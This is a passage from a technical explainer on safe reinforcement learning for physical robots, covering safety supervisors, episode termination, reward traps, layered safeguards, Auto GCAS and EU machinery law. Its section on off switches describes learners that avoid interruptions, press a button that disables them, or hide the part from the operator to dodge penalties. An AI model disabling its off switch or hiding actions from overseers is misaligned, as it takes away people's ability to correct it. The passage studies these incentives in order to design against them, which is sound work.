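Convergence also needs whatever the algorithm normally needs, such as enough exploration.

The argument treats the supervisor as part of the learner's world. With F(s, a) again as the supervisor's output for a proposed action a, the best achievable value of a state satisfies

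V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, F(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

where s′ is the state that follows F(s, a). The supervisor turns every proposal into a safe action, so the learner can never do better than the best safe action. It also passes every safe action unchanged, so the learner can have any safe action by proposing it. The maximum over all proposals therefore equals the maximum over safe actions alone. With a discount factor below 1, this equation has only one solution, so the two problems have the same best value.

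The same equation explains why the learner can come to depend on the supervisor. Suppose half a millimetre is the best safe push, with a value of 0.8. If the supervisor turns a 1-millimetre proposal into that push, the proposal is also worth 0.8, so the learner has no reason to prefer either. A policy that proposes 1 millimetre every time is optimal under the theorem, but it would press with 44 newtons if someone switched the supervisor off.

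The theorem covers the policy and supervisor together, while Hamilton and colleagues' tests with the supervisor off measured the policy alone, so both results can be right. If the supervisor will stay in place, the engineers can train with the proposed action and no penalty, and a penalty might even make the policy stay needlessly far from the limit. They may still want a small penalty, because a policy that hasn't learned to account for the supervisor can keep triggering it and make the machine shake.

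The paper tested the theorem on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In one task the car drove to a goal among pillars, and in the other it circled quickly inside a square wall. Each method ran with five seeds. One supervisor simulated up to 100 steps of a learned fallback and accepted an action only if the fallback could bring the car almost to a stop. It allowed no violations in either task. Another supervisor relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with two methods that had no supervisor.

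Both supervised learners matched or beat the final return of the unsupervised ones. In the circling task, the learner under the simulating supervisor also learned faster and reached the highest final return. This is probably because the fastest driving there is close to the wall, and the supervisor kept the learner from wasting attempts on crashes.

The fallback trained separately for 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the tasks, and the count of zero violations covers only the task training. This is no problem in a simulator, but on a physical bench someone would have to explain how the fallback learned about collisions.

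The assumption that the supervisor never changes is also easy to violate. An operator may catch fewer violations after lunch, or engineers may improve the supervisor's model halfway through the run, and either one changes the learner's environment. An over-cautious supervisor also breaks the theorem, but this is harder to notice because the learner can still converge, though only to the best policy that supervisor allows.

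### Ending the episode as a signal

Some methods dispense with penalties and cut off the reward at a violation. The method in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* ends the episode as soon as the learner exceeds its cost limit and gives it a fixed final reward. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) proved that if this reward is low enough, the best policy for the shortened task is also the best policy that respects the constraint. A policy that breaks the constraint earns only what it collected before the violation plus the final reward, so a low enough final reward leaves it with less than the best safe policy earns.

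A learner gets less experience when its episodes are cut short. In the maze used by Sun, Xu and colleagues, the learner started in the centre and its episode ended if it touched lava, so it rarely saw the far side. Standard learners therefore did badly. To help the policy generalise to places it hasn't visited, the researchers added a recurrent network that summarises the last few steps. Their method solved the easy maze with all ten seeds and the hard one with eight, while a standard off-policy learner solved each with two seeds.

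On a robot with many constraints, ending the episode at every violation can stop learning altogether. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", trained a simulated four-legged robot with more than 60 constraint terms on its joints, feet and body. When any violation ended the episode, the robot earned no reward at all, apparently because an untrained robot is always violating something. So they made the ending partial. At each step the program computes

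δ = max over i of pᵢ · clip(cᵢ / cᵢ_max, 0, 1)

where cᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, cᵢ_max a running estimate of the largest recent excess, and pᵢ the highest termination probability allowed for that limit. "Clip" keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. The program multiplies the present reward and all later ones by 1 − δ. The robot itself carries on moving, because the "termination" exists only in the learner's accounts.

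For the arm, suppose the largest recent excess is 10 newtons and p is 0.25. A reading of 42 newtons gives δ = 0.25 × 2/10 = 0.05, so the learner keeps 95 per cent of its future reward. At 50 newtons it keeps 75 per cent. Ten steps in a row at 42 newtons leave it with about 60 per cent. A slightly lighter push is always slightly better, so the learner can improve by gradually reducing its force.

Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for collisions and foot impacts, so that any breach could remove all future reward. For the other constraints, they raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. On flat ground in simulation, the trained robot exceeded its torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. A method that adds penalties to the learning objective exceeded it 8 per cent of the time and earned less reward. On a real robot crossing stairs, a slope and a platform, their policy succeeded in 79 per cent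 of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time.

Two simulation studies from 2026 use the method for space robots and show its weaknesses. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot with an arm for work on the Moon. It never broke its hard constraints, and it spent up to ten times less time breaking the soft ones than a policy trained without constraints. But they stress that a soft constraint is a strong preference, not a guarantee. If a slight breach earns more reward than the small δ takes away, the best policy commits it. And because the formula takes the maximum over the constraints, only the breach with the largest δ counts at any moment. An arm that is already pressing too hard gets no further penalty for entering the camera's zone if that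 breach has the smaller δ.

The other weakness is that a limit covering both rough and delicate phases gets its scale from the rough one. If the bench arm sometimes bangs into the table and exceeds its limit by 60 newtons, an excess of 2 newtons during insertion gives a δ of only 0.008. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) splits the limit into a loose one that always applies and a tight one that applies only during contact, each with its own scale. The paper's policy, trained to catch tumbling debris with a two-armed spacecraft, succeeded in 99.5 per cent of 1,000 simulated trials.

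None of these methods prevents the violation it learns from, which is acceptable in a simulator. On real hardware, the supervisor's intervention can trigger the penalty instead, so the learner loses reward for a push that the supervisor blocked.

### The trap of negative rewards

Ending an episode punishes a learner only if it expected positive reward from continuing. In the lava maze, the learner lost 0.1 points per step until it reached the goal, and an episode lasted 32 steps. A learner that hasn't yet found the goal loses 3.2 points by wandering safely for the whole episode, but only 0.8 if it walks into the lava after eight steps. Unless the final reward makes up the difference, early experience teaches the learner that walking into the lava is better than wandering safely.

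On the pendulum task, the original reward was never above zero, so the learner might have found that falling as quickly as possible gave the best score. Hamilton and colleagues avoided this by adding 5 to every reward, so that most steps earn a positive reward and staying up for all 200 steps is worth up to 1,000.

Constraints as Terminations needs non-negative rewards for a similar reason. Suppose the arm earns 0.2 for progress and loses 0.5 for wasting energy, a total of −0.3. If it exceeds the force limit with δ = 0.25, the program multiplies that total by 0.75, so the violation improves it to −0.225. The lunar study recommends turning every penalty into a bounded positive reward, so that the arm earns up to 0.5 for saving energy instead of losing up to 0.5 for wasting it.

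The same problem can arise on a bench without any special method. If the arm receives a small penalty for each second and a supervisor stop ends the episode without a penalty, an arm that struggles with insertion may learn to push hard immediately to trigger a stop.

### Avoiding the off switch, or seeking it

An interruption can also teach the learner about the person who interrupts. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, which is worth more. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, someone shuts it down and carries it in. Suppose fetching earns 1, sorting earns 0.6 and an interrupted trip earns nothing. Fetching then averages 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors even when it is dry. The interruptions have changed the task in a way nobody wanted.

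They call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it comes to act as though no further interruptions would occur. It neither avoids them nor tries to bring them about. Whether a learner has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning, which is off-policy, moves its estimate for an action towards

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

and Sarsa, an on-policy relative, moves it towards

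r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action actually taken next

Suppose the arm's quickest route passes near the camera. Carrying on from there is worth 0.9, but half the time the operator makes the arm retreat, which is worth 0.1. Q-learning uses the value of the best action, so it values the position at 0.9 however often she steps in. Sarsa uses the value of the action actually taken, so its estimate averages 0.5. If a slower route that the operator never interrupts is worth 0.7, the Sarsa learner takes it. Sarsa can also become biased toward interruptions. If the operator straightens the part each time she steps in, the learner may come to value the positions that make her do so.

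Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible without modification, provided that the interruptions still let it try every action often enough. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too, by having its update use the action that the learner's own policy would have chosen instead of the one forced on it. The proofs cover learners that store a separate estimate for every state and action, so they don't guarantee the same for large neural networks.

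The result also depends on the program storing the retreat as the action taken. If the program instead stores the proposed movement as the action and the retreat as its outcome, Q-learning treats moving on as an action that fails half the time, and it learns to avoid the place, as Sarsa does. This second kind of record does suit a permanent supervisor, because the learner is supposed to take that supervisor's interventions into account.

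*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this. The learner must cross a grid to a goal, and the short path runs over a square where, half the time, an interruption holds the learner until the episode ends. A button off the path disables the interruption. Suppose reaching the goal gives 50 points, each step subtracts 1, and an episode lasts 100 steps. A 7-step short path scores 43 without an interruption and −100 with one, an average of −28.5. A 13-step detour to press the button always scores 37. An on-policy learner trained on those scores therefore has an incentive to press the button, and the on-policy algorithm in the paper's experiments learned to do so, while the off-policy one did not.

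Penalising interventions can therefore do harm as well as good. The penalty is meant to teach the learner to avoid being interrupted, and when an automatic supervisor reads the joint positions, the learner can only do that by staying away from the zone. With a human operator, there are other ways. An arm that loses a point whenever she presses hold could learn that it loses fewer when the gripper hides the part from her, or late in her shift. Saunders and colleagues could safely penalise their Atari learners for every human block, because the overseer saw each frame and no move in the game could hide it from her. On a bench, it is safer to penalise a measured quantity, such as the force the policy commanded, and to keep the operator's stops out of the reward.

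## How should the four responses be combined?

The fastest tested mechanism should act closest to the limit, and people should step in wherever they have time to respond. Resets clear up afterwards, and the stopping rules apply throughout. The order depends on the hazard, so one machine may need several arrangements. The bench arm, for example, needs different arrangements for the camera, contact force and an unexpected mug.

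### Six questions about each hazard

Designers should first try to remove the hazard. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), puts removal first, then protective devices, then warnings to the user. Moving the camera 30 centimetres further away may cost less than any supervisor. For the hazards that remain, designers can work through six questions in order.

1. Is the harm reversible? If a violation only scrapes the rim, it may be enough to log it and reset. If it could injure someone or ruin the camera, something has to act beforehand, and a reset or a stopped run can only prevent the next one.
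2. How long is the time to violation? Designers should measure it at the highest speed the learner can reach. Below about a second, only an automatic response is fast enough. A few seconds allow an attentive operator to press a button, and she needs minutes to work out a cause.
3. Is there a tested supervisor for this hazard? A supervisor that has only ever stopped the arm short of the camera is untested for contact force. If there is none and the time is short, the engineers should slow the machine down or keep the task in simulation.
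4. Can a person see the hazard coming? She can see a mug or a tilted part, but not a crack inside the metal. If neither a person nor a sensor can detect the danger, the only protection left is to limit force and speed.
5. Is a safe state reachable, and does stopping lead to one? An arm in free air is safe when it stops, but an arm pressing on the rim or a humanoid in mid-stride is not.
6. How often will the response be needed? Software should handle hourly demands. A person can handle a few a year if she practises in between.

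A supervisor that detects every danger is still useless if it has no safe state to go to, so the answer to the fifth question can outweigh good answers to the earlier ones.

The table compares the four responses, using the invented prices and measured times from earlier sections.

| Response | Speed | Reliability | Cost per use | Standing cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Hundredths to tenths of a second | From no violations to about 15% of episodes in simulated tests | About $1 of bench time | $2,000 to build, little to run | Its model or sensor is wrong |
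| Operator | 0.25 s for an expected signal, 5–10 minutes for a diagnosis | About 9 in 10 under good conditions | A minute of her time | $40 an hour if she watches, little if she is on call | She looks away or waits too long |
| Reset | 5–10 s by script, 2 minutes or more with a person at hand | 70% per lift (assumed) | The time it takes | Writing and testing the routine | It starts after the damage, or the part stays stuck |
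| Ending the run | About a second to halt, minutes to hours to decide | Very high where cutting the power is safe | $50 an hour of idle bench, plus any discarded training | Almost none | The decision comes too late |

### A machine that overrides its pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on fighter aircraft is a well-documented example of software that takes control from a person at the last moment. It saved the unconscious student pilot over Arizona in 2016. Air Force Magazine reports that engineers had previously put six different warning systems on the F-16, and the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot. Many warnings also came too early, which annoyed pilots until they ignored them or switched them off.

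The new system had to avoid interfering with competent pilots. Test pilots flew at the ground from many angles and did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The team therefore set the system to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, which is too late for a pilot to recover unaided but early enough for the computer. The pilot first sees converging arrows on the display and hears a warning. The computer then pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

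Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, the US Air Force's own account, gives the system's three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. It makes sense for preventing collisions to come last, because pilots would probably switch off a system that endangered or obstructed them on ordinary flights, as they did the warnings. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) specifies part of the first requirement: the recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft's structure or cause uncontrollable flight.

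In 103 test flights, the automatic ground collision avoidance system made 1,670 recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were representative of real emergencies, the failure rate is below about 0.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system, credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

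A supervisor for a learning machine can copy the timing but not necessarily the priorities. The learner is wrong more often than the pilot, so interfering with it does less harm, and engineers can set the supervisor to step in earlier.

### Setting the triggers

Auto GCAS triggers based on the time remaining, because a fixed altitude that is safe in a shallow dive can be too low in a steep one. The equivalent for the arm is its spare time before it must start braking for the camera's zone, the d/v − v/2a calculated earlier.

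Each layer should trigger early enough to finish before the next one has to start. If T is a layer's response time,

trigger of a layer = its own T + trigger of the layer behind it

Suppose a separate safety controller stands behind the supervisor and needs 0.05 seconds to apply the brakes. The supervisor needs 0.15 seconds and the operator, who is watching with her hand on the button, needs 1 second. The triggers are then 0.05, 0.2 and 1.2 seconds of spare time. With braking at 2 metres per second squared, they correspond to these distances from the zone:

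| Layer | Trigger (spare time) | Distance at 0.5 m/s | Distance at 0.05 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 1.2 s | 66 cm | 6.1 cm |
| Supervisor | 0.2 s | 16 cm | 1.1 cm |
| Separate safety controller | 0.05 s | 9 cm | 0.3 cm |

The supervisor must now act at 16 centimetres instead of the 14 it needed alone, because it has to finish braking without tripping the safety controller. At the higher speed, the operator would have to act at 66 centimetres. An arm that works 20 centimetres from the zone would alarm her constantly, so she can't be a layer at that speed. These distances include no margin for measurement error, so engineers should add one.

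### What hands over to what

Suppose the supervisor has just blocked a push. Its fallback lifts the arm until it is steady, which the engineers might define as staying still with less than 5 newtons of force at the wrist for half a second. If the attempt can continue, the policy then regains control. If the supervisor has already acted three times in this attempt, the reset routine takes over instead. The reset should wait until the arm is steady because its planned path assumes an arm at rest.

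After three failed lifts, the arm calls an operator and waits clear of the socket with its brakes on. If no one comes, it keeps waiting. The operator takes control with one deliberate action and gives it back with another, so two controllers never drive the motors at once.

The stopping rules can interrupt this sequence at any point. A broken hard limit ends the run even if the first lift would have cleared the jam. When the separate safety controller trips, the engineers should pause the run even if nothing broke, because the supervisor should have acted first.

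### The bench arm

Damage to the camera would be permanent and there is little time to prevent it, but a tested supervisor exists and stopping in free air is safe. The supervisor should therefore respond first, with the separate safety controller as backup. The speed cap of 0.05 metres per second only needs to apply near the camera.

Contact force can rise by 1 newton every hundredth of a second, too fast for a person to help. The supervisor rejects any push that it predicts will end above 36 newtons, so from 34 newtons it can allow a push of only 0.2 millimetres. A second force sensor, mounted under the socket and connected to a simple switch, halts the arm at 38 newtons, 0.02 seconds before the force could reach the 40-newton limit. In the earlier example, the supervisor let a push reach 39 newtons, which would now trip the switch. A halted arm is still pressing, so the switch also has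 to make the arm lift.

Kim and colleagues used a similar sensor under the motors on their factory line, because their cameras couldn't reliably detect a stuck cable. When the load was too high, the robot pulled the cable back by a random 2.5 to 4 millimetres and tried again. Two of its 324 cable operations still failed, because the program decided too early that the cable was fully in. A force layer can't detect that mistake, so the bench also needs a separate success check at the end of each attempt.

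A tilted part or a stray mug calls for human eyes but rarely for instant action. The operator is on call, and she judges a picture of each stop when she has time. If the second sensor and switch cost $500 and catch four in five of the supervisor's misses, and each miss costs $2,000, the run's expected cost is:

- $2,000 to build the supervisor
- $500 for the sensor and switch
- $200 for needless stops
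- $200 for the operator's reviews
- $400 for the remaining misses

The total is $3,300, compared with $4,200 for the supervisor alone and $5,950 with an operator watching throughout.

### A walking robot

Suppose a humanoid robot is learning to walk, with its centre of mass 0.7 metres above the floor. A fall onto bare concrete costs $1,000, and in the first weeks the robot falls 20 times per hour of practice. A fence and a light curtain keep people away.

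The robot tips over like an upright stick. Its tilt grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.27 seconds (√(0.7/9.81)), so going from 5 degrees to 30 takes about half a second. An operator might react in that time, but she has no useful button to press, because cutting the power makes the robot fall. A supervisor with a balance controller as its fallback will prevent some falls, but a robot that has just started learning will still fall often.

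The designers should therefore make falls reversible by adding a slack overhead harness with a winch. Falls can then have a budget instead of a hard limit. The harness also makes a power cut safe, because the strap holds the robot's weight. The balance controller acts first, then the joints go soft and the strap catches the robot, and then the power can go off.

The winch also serves as the reset. If it stands the robot up in 20 seconds, 20 falls take about 7 minutes, while an operator who needs 130 seconds each time would take 43 minutes. The robot calls the operator only when the winch fails three times or a joint check finds damage, and she inspects the strap at the start of each shift. The robot may learn to rely on the harness, as other learners rely on a supervisor, so the program should record the load on the strap and end the episode when the strap tightens.

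A person crossing the light curtain is a different hazard and can suffer permanent harm. The response is the upright stop that the Siemens team tested, and the same formula sets the curtain's distance.

### Heating an office

For example, a learner might adjust an office building's boiler and valves every ten minutes to save energy. The rooms must not fall below 18 °C. On a cold day with the heating off, they cool by 1 °C an hour, and the radiators take 30 minutes to warm them noticeably.

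Here a person can respond first. At 19.5 °C the system messages the caretaker. The rooms would reach 18 °C in 90 minutes, but the radiators need the last 30 to take effect, so the process safety time is 60 minutes. The usual rule gives the caretaker half of that, or 30 minutes. If he takes 5 minutes to notice the message, 10 to find the cause and 10 to fix it, he needs 25. He can also recognise a false alarm, such as one caused by an open window next to the sensor.

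If the operator doesn't act, the building's old thermostat takes over at 18.7 °C, 48 minutes after the message. That leaves 42 minutes, and the radiators need 30. At night, when nobody is on duty, the thermostat is the only response.

A reset is of little use here, because nobody can return a building to this morning's temperature in a few seconds. Ending the run loses only the energy saving, since the old thermostat can run the heating indefinitely. The engineers can therefore stop the run on much weaker evidence than they would need on the bench.

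The boiler is an exception to having a person respond first, because it can overheat in minutes. It needs a mechanical cut-out that neither the caretaker nor the learner can adjust. The messages to the caretaker also have to be rare. If he gets six a night, he will silence his phone, much as the pilots silenced their warnings.

### Who may override whom

A stop overrides everything else, and the Machinery Regulation gives the stop control priority over the start controls. The learner must not override the supervisor or edit its limits.

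It is harder to decide whether the supervisor may override the operator. When she steers the arm by hand near the camera, she can misjudge the distance as easily as the policy can, so the supervisor should stay on. But it should accept any command of hers that increases the margin. The first pilot Auto GCAS saved pulled back on the stick during the recovery, reached seven times the force of gravity instead of five, and recovered roughly 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone.

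Sometimes the operator needs to exceed a limit, for example when a wedged part takes 50 newtons to pull out. The regulation allows a machine to run with a protective device disabled under strict conditions. The operator has to select a mode that locks out the others. The dangerous movement may continue only while she holds a control and only at reduced risk, and touching the machine's sensors must not set it off. If the design can't meet all these conditions, it needs other protective measures. The emergency stop has to work in every mode.

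### Layers that fail together

Layers can share a map, a model or an assumption as well as a sensor. AFRL notes that Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital map of the terrain. If the map lacks a new radio mast, the warning and the automatic recovery will probably both fail to account for it. The pilot's view through the canopy doesn't depend on the map, but it helps only if the pilot is conscious and it is daylight.

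A shared model is harder to notice than a shared sensor. If engineers tune the supervisor in the same simulator that trained the policy, and the simulated metal is too soft, both will underestimate the force of a push. A shared assumption can be harder still to notice. Engineers may have designed the arm's supervisor, reset routine and success check on the assumption that the gripper holds one part. If it picks up two that are stuck together, all three may fail. The engineers can look for such links by listing every layer's sensors, power supply, software, training data and the person who set its limits. Anything listed for more than one layer is a possible common cause of failure.

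Layers can also work against each other. Air Force Magazine describes a second automatic system that prevents collisions between aircraft. Pulling up to avoid the ground could cause a midair collision, and dodging another aircraft could steer the jet into the ground. The second system therefore has nine manoeuvres to choose from, and the team had to make each system account for the other's hazard. On the bench, lifting the arm 2 centimetres relieves the force on the part but breaks the other constraint if the camera hangs just above the socket. Engineers should test every fallback against all the constraints, not only the one that triggers it.

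### Revising the arrangement as the learner changes

Suppose the engineers set the operator's alert to trigger 6 centimetres from the zone, which is right for an arm moving at 0.05 metres per second. If they raise the speed cap to 0.1 metres per second to save time, the same distance leaves her 0.58 seconds to respond instead of 1.2. A trigger based on how much time she has left adjusts to the arm's speed, but it still assumes that she responds in one second. That figure needs measuring again as the policy improves, because she will have fewer interventions to practise on.

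Gao and colleagues advise checking the monitors and filters whenever a new version of the policy goes live. They add that going back to an older version means restoring a compatible configuration as well as the policy's weights. Suppose the policy from hour 40 learned under a supervisor that allowed pushes of up to 39 newtons, and the limit is now 36. The old policy will keep proposing pushes that the supervisor rejects, and the intervention count may trigger a stopping rule although nothing is broken.

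The engineers should also review the triggers after any new tool, object or task is introduced, and whenever the rate of interventions changes markedly. Until they have done so, the system should keep the old settings and run at a reduced speed.

### What European law requires

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 directive. It does not cover machines specially designed and built for research and for temporary use in a laboratory, which may include the bench arm. It would cover an identical arm on a production line, even if the company built that arm for its own use.

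Several of its rules concern machines with what it calls "self-evolving behaviour". The maker's risk assessment has to include hazards that are foreseeable from the way the machine is meant to change. The control system must not let the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Once the maker has set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings or rules in ways that could be dangerous, even during learning. On a plain reading, a learner may change how it moves but may not relax its force limit.

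Software-based safety systems must record the data behind their safety decisions, and the maker must keep the records for a year. The regulation also has a separate assessment procedure for machine-learning components that perform a safety function. That procedure would probably apply to a learned safety critic if it protected the arm, but it would not apply to a supervisor that only evaluates a fixed braking formula.

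The control system of a mobile machine that works without a permanent operator must carry out the safety functions by itself, even when a remote human supervisor gives orders. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. Emergency stops may serve only as a backup to other safeguards.

Since 27 July 2026, most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The stated reason is to avoid overlapping rules while keeping the same level of protection. The Machinery Regulation's January 2027 date did not change.

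Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that workers face a two-year gap without binding AI rules for safety functions. The gap is real, but the transfer isn't its only cause. The same amendment postponed the AI Act's own high-risk rules for products to 2 August 2028, so machinery would have waited until then anyway. The article's stronger complaint is that manufacturers may rely on voluntary standards in the meantime, and these can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

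### Who should have the last word?

People who want a person ready at all times point to hazards that nobody listed. Social Europe describes a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, and the driver brakes just in time. The article argues that effective human oversight should remain possible, but that the driver should not be the safety system and that responsibility lies with those who design, make and deploy the machine. A driver who has learned to rely on the brake may also react later than one who never had it. The Machinery Regulation tells designers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration.

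Many robot researchers would hand most interventions to software. Programs such as UniIntervene have cut the share of time people spend at the controls, and Kim and colleagues' factory line needed a worker only every 12 to 15 minutes, to load and unload parts. Only software can practically handle demands that come every hour and last a fraction of a second. But most of these projects measured labour and task success, which are poor evidence about rare accidents.

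Safety engineers who credit only certified hardware object to this. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a supervisor misses fewer than one demand in 10,000, its makers need about 30,000 successes in a row. At the bench's 1.2 demands an hour, that takes nearly three years, and the policy would have to stay the same throughout. A power switch with decades of failure records doesn't need such a trial. But certified hardware mostly handles simple quantities such as force, speed and the presence of a person. It can't recognise a tilted part or keep a humanoid on its feet.

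The hardware engineers have the better case where a violation could injure someone, because no team can collect 30,000 successes with people at risk. On the bench, where the worst outcome is a broken camera, requiring certification would waste money. The case for a human operator is strongest when something unforeseen happens or someone has to decide whether to restart.

The history of Auto GCAS suggests that opinions about final authority can change with evidence. According to a note from NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, pilots insisted on keeping final authority, so the early test team let them override the system at any time. Extensive testing and discussions with F-22 test pilots changed that attitude. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* nevertheless lists a pilot override, so a conscious pilot can refuse the system's help. The system acts automatically if the pilot is unconscious.
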